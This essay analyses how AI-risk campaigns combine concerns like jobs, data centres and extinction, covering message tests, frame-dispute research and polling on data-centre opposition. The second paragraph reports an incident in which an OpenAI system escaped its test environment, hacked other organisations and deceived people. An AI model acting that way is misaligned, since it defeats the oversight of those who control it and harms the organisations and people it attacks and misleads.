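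The script that worked began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then covered the attack on Hugging Face, followed by future catastrophes in which people use AI to cause mass harm or control others, or AI itself threatens humanity. It ended with proposed rules, such as government testing, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency off switch for AI. Like PauseAI's jobs page, the script links all its concerns and proposals in one message and moves from the familiar to the unfamiliar.

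The first version of the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to persuade people that a catastrophe was possible, and did not mention Hugging Face. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script described how OpenAI's system escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", and that dangers people had dismissed as fearmongering now seemed plausible. Participants began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* as reference points.

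The first round is discouraging for campaigns that amplify trust in experts, at least when the experts run AI companies. The comparison between the rounds is less clear than the firm suggests, because the firm also changed other things. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The summary does not give the number of participants or any scores. It also does not describe any group that heard only about present harms or only about catastrophe, or any measure of whether participants took action afterwards.

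In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This suggests that a campaigner who wanted only testing and incident reports might do just as well by raising concerns about jobs and children alone. But none of the six policies would halt the development of more powerful systems. Support for a halt may well depend on believing that the systems could be catastrophic, since people would have to give up more.

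The second round also casts some doubt on the earlier rankings. Trippenbach and his colleagues and Social Change Lab both tested their messages before the Hugging Face attack, when people who warned about loss of control had few well-known incidents to point to. People who warned about children could name a child who had been harmed, so the researchers were comparing an abstract danger with concrete ones. Trippenbach and his colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation, which suggests that the difficulty is extinction itself, but none of the presentations they tested could have used the attack.

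### An experiment on linked messages

Existing studies rank single concerns and do not measure frame extension or frame bridging, which combine concerns. Nobody can predict how a combination will do from the scores of its parts. On Social Change Lab's index, for example, the environment scores 100 and extinction scores 14. A leaflet about both might do as well as one about the environment alone, if readers focus on the part that interests them. It might do worse, if mentioning extinction makes the rest seem less credible. It might also do better than a leaflet about either one, if readers take the two together as a sign that the technology is out of control.

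The simplest test would randomly assign participants to four groups. One would read a text about extinction, one about job loss, one about both, and one a neutral text about AI. The texts would be the same length, name the same sponsor and end with the same request. As an invented example, suppose 10% of the neutral group signed a petition, compared with 14% of the extinction group and 22% of the jobs group. The extinction text would have added 4 percentage points and the jobs text 12. If these effects added up, 26% of the group that read about both would sign. A result of 22% would mean that adding extinction to the jobs text made no difference, and 18% would mean that it made people less likely to sign.

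Researchers usually express this as an interaction. If N, E, J and L are the proportions who sign after the neutral, extinction, jobs and linked texts, the interaction is L − E − J + N. It is zero when the effects add up, positive when the concerns reinforce each other and negative when the linked text's effect is smaller than the other two effects added together. An organisation deciding what to print should also compare L with the larger of E and J, since the interaction can be negative even when the linked text gets the most people to sign.

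Two further groups would help to separate the four processes. One would read the linked text with a trade union as co-signatory and author of the paragraph on jobs, which would be frame bridging. The other would read a version that blamed both dangers on a few unaccountable companies, which would be an attempt at frame transformation. The original linked text, whose sponsor exists to prevent extinction, would be frame extension for readers who cared mainly about jobs, but it might only amplify the beliefs of readers who already shared the sponsor's fear. The researchers would therefore have to ask people about their concerns, and whom they blame for them, in a separate survey a few weeks earlier, so that these questions did not influence responses in the experiment.

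Participants should see two petitions in random order, one to protect workers and one to prohibit superintelligence. If the linked text increased signatures for the workers' petition but not for the superintelligence one, it would have raised the total without helping the sponsor's main cause. Signing is easy, so the researchers should also invite participants to join the sponsor's mailing list and to give up part of their participation fee. Six months later, they should count how many are still subscribed. They could then tell a random half of the subscribers that the sponsor mainly works on extinction, and see how many leave. This would test the objection that people recruited through their worries about jobs will feel deceived.

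The extinction text is worth running in two versions, one with a general warning and one with the Hugging Face attack, to find out whether people respond badly to the subject or to its remoteness. Each additional version makes the experiment more expensive. If about a quarter of people sign, as in the British trial, researchers need roughly 1,250 people per group, or 7,500 for six groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points at the usual significance level. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 3,400 per group, or more than 20,000 altogether.

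In its Manifund proposal, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or roughly $4 each if that number was per country and $8 each if it covered both countries. At those rates, recruiting 7,500 people would cost between about $30,000 and $60,000, plus researchers' time. The Future of Life Institute said it could spend up to $8 million on the Protect What's Human advertisements.

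## What combining issues costs a movement

Tests of campaign messages usually measure a reader's response within minutes. An organisation that recruits people by taking up a second issue has to work with them for years, and the problems this causes may only appear during that time. Sociologists have found such problems in a Catholic reform movement, the American peace movement and American trade unions.

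### Quarrels in movements that widened their aims

In their review of this research, Benford and Snow reported that movements often extend their frames but that doing so has "various hazards and constraints". Two of the studies they cite found that extension led to more conflict among members. McCallion and Maines studied the liturgical movement, which sought to renew Catholic worship in the period of the Second Vatican Council, and Benford studied nuclear disarmament groups in Austin. People in both movements argued about ideological purity, efficiency and turf. For example, a disarmament activist might object that a campaign on racial injustice diluted the message, took up volunteers' time or was another organisation's job.

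Benford called these disagreements frame disputes. Activists may disagree about what is wrong, what to do, or only which presentation will attract the most people. In Austin, the disputes affected how the groups organised themselves, got on with each other and saw their identity. Benford concluded that the disputes both harmed and helped the movement. An argument can drive members away, but it can also make a group decide on its purpose.

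Leaders do not always choose to extend a movement's frame. Babb, who studied the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886, found that constituents could extend the frame themselves, and that the movement could become unstable when its leaders disliked the result. Cornfield and Fletcher studied the American Federation of Labor from 1881 to 1955 and concluded that market and political institutions "seemed to constrain and compel" it to widen its appeal. Either could happen to a catastrophic-risk organisation. Recruits who joined because of a leaflet about jobs might want the group to campaign for redundancy pay, and a legislature that held hearings only on children and jobs would push the group to talk about those subjects.

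These methods are better at showing how extension goes wrong than how often it does. Benford's fieldwork let him see who disagreed with whom and why, but those groups might have quarrelled about something else if they had never taken up a second issue. Historians can follow a federation for seventy years and check whether its appeals changed after the law or the labour market did, but they have to rely on surviving records. None of the four findings, as Benford and Snow summarise them, rests on a comparison with a similar movement that kept to one issue.

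In *Coalition Framing and the Challenge of a Consonant Frame Pyramid* (2003), a study of organisations working together on homelessness, Croteau and Hicks argued that a coalition also has to make the frames of individuals, member organisations and the coalition itself fit together. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows how this can fail. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supported the declaration but published its own supplement, so its frame openly differed from the coalition's. The people who signed Ekō's version, which does not mention superintelligence, may not know that the coalition wants to prohibit it.

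AI advocates already argue about purity, efficiency and turf, the three kinds of dispute that McCallion, Maines and Benford described. On purity, a reader's comment on Transformer warned against presenting extinction risk as part of a "broader lefty-activist omnicause", a bundle of left-wing causes that activists treat as one. On efficiency, *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, advises advocates not to waste political capital on stopping construction. On turf, researchers who spent years documenting bias resent the influence of people who arrived later with warnings of catastrophe. These examples show disagreement, but no AI organisation seems to have published figures on how many members it lost after widening its message.

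### The fear of capture

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argues that other causes would take over a popular movement for AI safety. Leicht observes that few people are moved by technical arguments about loss of control, so organisers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, or people who dislike technology companies. Those recruits would commit to a specific demand and feel betrayed if the leaders changed it.

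Leicht expects that AI safety campaigners will have to change their demands, because researchers don't yet know which policies would make advanced AI safe. For example, he thinks a pause at the level of GPT-4, or special rules for any system whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, would have been an unworkable demand by the time he wrote. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so AI safety leaders would struggle to explain why they had changed course, and members would drift towards causes with more visible results. Politicians could then respond to the general wish for "AI regulation" with laws that do little about catastrophic risk.

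The argument about changing demands is weaker against organisations that want a prohibition. Leicht wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, which had united British voters who wanted it for very different reasons. A month later, the Future of Life Institute demanded a prohibition on superintelligence, which is just as ambitious and does not depend on a particular number of operations. His argument about more popular causes still applies, since someone who signed out of concern about economic obsolescence might be content with a generous scheme for displaced workers.

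Leicht also worries that organised support would look less genuine. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so partly because opposition to the ban was clearly spontaneous. If groups with AI safety funding had built that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial. He would prefer a mix of narrow organisations, each speaking credibly for one constituency. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against sexual images of children. Such a mix would be close to frame bridging, but without a common declaration.

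Some alliances last only because the members misunderstand each other. The AI researcher Andrew Critch called these "conflationary alliances" in a 2023 essay about the word "consciousness". He had found that people who agreed on the value of consciousness meant different things by it, so a precise definition would have divided them. "Safety" may work the same way in AI campaigns. A parent may mean a chatbot that does not encourage self-harm, while a catastrophic-risk advocate means a system that cannot escape human control. Similarly, PauseAI uses "pause" to mean an international halt to training the most powerful systems, but a town council may mean 180 days without new building permits. Before campaigning together, partners could test for this by each writing down what law would be enough for them to stop campaigning.

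A related objection is that job loss and loss of control are separate problems. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that a slowdown would not solve job loss, which needs its own policies on automation, and that extinction risk needs a treaty with international monitoring of computing power. Tegmark and Kulveit's group connect the two problems through profit or people's declining economic importance. Both sides could be right, because problems with the same cause can need different remedies. Someone who accepted that automation leads to loss of control would still have to decide whether to campaign for retraining or for a treaty.

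### How large the opposition to data centres is

Data centres house the computers that run AI systems and most other internet services. Opposition to building them in the United States is a good test of these worries because it is a mass movement with mixed motives, and its demand for a moratorium sounds like PauseAI's.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, about as much as in all of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion over the next three months and estimates that there are 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii.

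Heatmap Pro, a data service linked to the news site Heatmap, counts only cancellations that followed sustained opposition. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts Heatmap's total at at least $260 billion by the end of September, about half of it since July. That leaves roughly $130 billion for the first half of the year, compared with Data Center Watch's $198 billion. Heatmap's lower figure is unsurprising, since it leaves out projects that were only delayed. Both totals are rough because many developers do not disclose their planned spending.

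The polls also differ, partly because pollsters asked the question differently. In March, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% opposed a centre in their area, 48% of them strongly, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that ended the same month found only 49% against local data centres, but it let people say that they neither supported nor opposed them. Annenberg's summer survey found 61% opposed, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. In August, Heatmap Pro and the pollster Embold Research found 75% opposed. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre.

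People have also protested and voted against data centres. On 18 July 2026 opponents held 142 protests in 42 states (Reuters, *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states*, 2026). At the midterm elections on 3 November, voters in ten states chose new limits in 40 of 41 local measures (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not officials, introduced more than half of the measures, and cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, these voters were not responding to a well-funded advertising campaign against data centres, and Leicht's worry about artificial support does not apply to them.

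### What the opponents want

Most opponents of data centres give reasons other than AI itself. When Gallup asked them for their reasons in an open question in April, half mentioned the resources that data centres consume, mainly water and energy, and 16% mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI. In January, the Pew Research Center had found that 39% of Americans thought data centres mostly bad for the environment and 38% thought them mostly bad for home energy costs, but more thought them good than bad for local jobs (25% to 15%).

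The demands reflect these reasons. In the November votes, the most common measure, particularly in the Midwest, limited how much electricity a data centre could draw, typically to 25 megawatts. Others restricted the size of buildings, protected farmland, gave residents a say in large projects or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) describes stricter measures, including outright bans passed by voters in at least six places and a Kansas measure that prohibits for ten years any centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

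Larger organisations ask for similar things. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, wants local pauses until developers are open about their projects and somebody monitors the air, water and soil. It also wants an end to secret agreements between companies and officials. It is partly concerned about where developers build. An organiser in Florida told Mother Jones that companies were choosing marginalised and mostly Black communities. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a temporary national halt to give governments time to write rules.

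The best evidence so far suggests that people have become more opposed to data centres without becoming more worried about AI in general. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose by 12 percentage points between the spring and summer surveys. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference within the margin of error, and the share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Heavy AI users were more optimistic about AI than non-users, but 60% of them opposed a local data centre, compared with 64% of non-users.

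Four months is a short time, and the survey covered the public as a whole, so people who joined a campaign may have changed their minds about AI without affecting the totals. But the survey gives catastrophic-risk advocates little reason to expect that anger about electricity bills will by itself turn into fear of superintelligence. It also fits Leicht's claim in *Seductive Salience* that "AI politics will be about politics, not AI".

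### Whether stopping a project slows frontier AI

A town that refuses a data centre may not advance the halt that PauseAI and ControlAI want, because the developer can build somewhere else. The AI Now Institute describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected people who breathe the same air. The institute uses this case to argue for a national moratorium.

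A limit of 25 megawatts would keep out the largest facilities. Meta has arranged for 7 gigawatts of power, 280 times that amount, for its Hyperion site in Louisiana. But the limit applies only in the town that adopts it, and companies can keep using their existing data centres. The National Law Review article, which advises developers and investors, suggests that owners of existing centres could charge higher rents because they will face less new competition. If so, the richest AI companies would be best able to pay, and smaller companies and universities might feel the shortage first.

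Local refusals could still matter if there were enough of them. Heatmap Pro's data suggest that about half of the projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled, and that projects worth about $1 trillion now face opposition. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* describes a New York executive order that pauses state environmental permits for centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Texas has also paused permits for large centres. Nobody has measured how any of this affects frontier development. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* speculates that even a full year without construction across the United States might delay frontier systems by only months, since companies would use their existing computers better and prepare to build again. A government that was ready to use those months could benefit from them, but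 the post expresses doubt that Sanders has a plan for the extra time.

The value of cancelled projects also overstates how much local opponents have slowed AI, though it does measure their strength. The $260 billion of cancellations equals about a third of the more than $800 billion that large technology companies may spend this year on data centres and AI. But a cancelled project might have taken several years to build, so the two figures cover different periods. A company may also spend the same money in another state, and some of the buildings would have served video streaming or online shopping.

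### Working with catastrophic-risk advocates

The clearest connection between the two causes is Humans First, which coordinated the July protests. Alex McCoy works for it, as does Joe Allen, who was at the New Orleans meeting. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) describes it as a conservative organisation that wants an "America First AI policy". TechRadar's *US conservatives organize nationwide day of protest* reports that the group's leader, a Tea Party veteran, called for protest against the expansion of data centres and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". This appeal links the two causes, and the shared guest list in New Orleans is some evidence of bridging, but not evidence that catastrophic-risk organisations ran the protests or shaped their demands.

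The two causes come closest together in a bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 to halt the construction of data centres nationwide. Sanders mentioned existential risk, the economy and people's loss of political power when he announced it. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* lists what Congress would have to enact before construction could resume: government review of AI products before release, policies to prevent job displacement, protection against higher electricity charges, a community veto over data centres, a ban on subsidies for them, and requirements to use union labour. Asterisk calls this a "progressive policy grab bag". Only the review bears directly on catastrophic risk, and Congress could satisfy it with a fairly weak test.

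The bill does have one provision that a catastrophic-risk advocate might have written. A comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* quotes a clause that would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect humanity from "AI safety concerns and existential risks". The clause matters because a halt in one country could move development to another. It shows that sponsors who care about jobs and electricity bills can also address extinction risk in a bill they control.

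Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, thinks such provisions would not survive negotiation. He points out that the same mix of left and right populists defeated the proposed ban on state AI laws, but that groups can unite to block a law much more easily than to write one. People worried about catastrophe would lose out in the bargaining over details, because unions, environmentalists and opponents of big technology companies would all have larger constituencies. They might get the building freeze without the restrictions on exports or on what companies do with AI internally. A politician facing an election would take the domestic victory and promise to deal with the treaty later. Leicht considers this worse than no pause, since he expects the money and talent to regroup in countries where democratic governments have less control.

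He also predicted that the alliance would put off moderates, citing centrist Democrats who had called the moratorium "idiocy" and "China First". Events since March have partly contradicted him. New York and Texas, whose governors belong to different parties, both paused permits, and voters of both parties supported the local measures. But the pauses in building give officials time to write rules on matters such as water, electricity and land use. This supports his other prediction, that moderates who borrow from such an alliance will take the popular parts and leave out the fear of catastrophe.

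Some opponents on the left also doubt that blocking construction is the right demand. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls it a tempting shortcut and argues that the harder task is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. Attempts to block construction can also fail, as in Maine, where the governor vetoed a moratorium that both chambers of the legislature had passed.

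### Shared demands and shared fears

People who share a fear may be satisfied by different remedies. Suppose residents and catastrophic-risk advocates march together because both are afraid of what AI companies are doing. If a company offers to pay for new power lines, the residents may reasonably stop protesting. The table lists concessions that could satisfy each concern. Matching concessions to concerns is a judgement, and some opponents would want more.

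| Concern | A typical demand | A concession that might satisfy it | Effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | A limit on power use | The company pays for its own power and transmission | Almost none |
| Water | A limit on daily use | Cooling that needs little water | Almost none |
| Pollution near homes | A pause until somebody monitors air and water | Cleaner power, or another site | Moves it, at most |
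| Secret deals | Public contracts and permits | Disclosure | None |
| Residents' lack of a say | A public vote | A vote that some projects win | Slower where voters refuse |
| Loss of control | An international halt to the most powerful systems | No local concession would do | Would stop it |

Companies and governments are already making such offers. According to Tom's Hardware, after one data centre in Virginia raised residents' electricity bills by 76%, the state required large operators to pay for transmission lines built only for them. The utility that will supply Hyperion claims that Meta's payments will save its other customers $20 billion over twenty years. The National Law Review article tells developers that projects that fund their own infrastructure or generate their own power may be in a good position to respond to voters. But some concessions create new opponents, because a company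 that builds its own gas plant to protect local bills adds to the pollution.

Differences in partners' reasons matter much less if they share a demand. Cathy Rogers, a consultant to Social Change Lab, makes this point about the climate movement in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Climate groups disagree about many things, including lawsuits and roadblocks, but they all want to slow and reverse global warming. Rogers wonders whether people worried about copyright, jobs, privacy and superintelligence could agree on a comparable aim. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI's American branch, says it welcomes people with any concern about AI "provided they agree with the group's proposed solutions", as Transformer puts it. Someone who joins because of water use doesn't threaten the organisation's purpose if she supports a pause on advanced AI, but she could weaken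 it if she thinks the pause is about data centre construction.

A coalition's demand has to be precise as well as shared. "Leave" united a majority of British voters in 2016, and politicians then spent years arguing over what kind of departure those people had voted for. A demand to "pause AI" could cause the same trouble unless it says which systems it covers, who must stop and under what conditions they could resume. A coalition should settle these points before it recruits widely, while the people who care about them can still influence the wording.

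A broad frame is least likely to displace the central demand when each partner needs that demand met before it can get what it wants. Benford and Snow describe Noonan's study of women's protest in Chile, where the left's frame in the 1950s and 1960s focused on the working class and had no room for feminism. Under the military government of the 1980s, opponents gathered around a broader frame, the return to democracy, which did have room for it. Feminists and trade unionists wanted different laws, but neither could expect much from a dictatorship, so neither could easily settle for less than democracy.

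Anyone who accepts Tegmark's account of the race to replace people might see a ban on superintelligence as a precondition of this kind for keeping their job. A resident worried about her well would not, because her council can protect the well while companies go on training more powerful systems. She and catastrophic-risk advocates might have a stronger common interest in laws that require AI companies to disclose what they are building and allow inspections, though they would want inspectors to check different things.

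Research on campaigns against waste incinerators suggests another way to widen a local fight. Walsh and colleagues (1993) thought that campaigners' early appeals to a wider public might matter more to the outcome than a town's wealth, its level of discontent or the size of the proposed plant. Their example was promoting recycling rather than simply opposing a plant nearby. Recycling reduces the need for incinerators everywhere, so the broader message strengthened the original objection. The equivalent for data centres would be a limit on the computing power that any company may use to train a system, which would apply wherever the company built. Opponents who care about water or electricity bills would still need a reason to want that limit, and few of Gallup's respondents gave AI itself as their reason for objecting.
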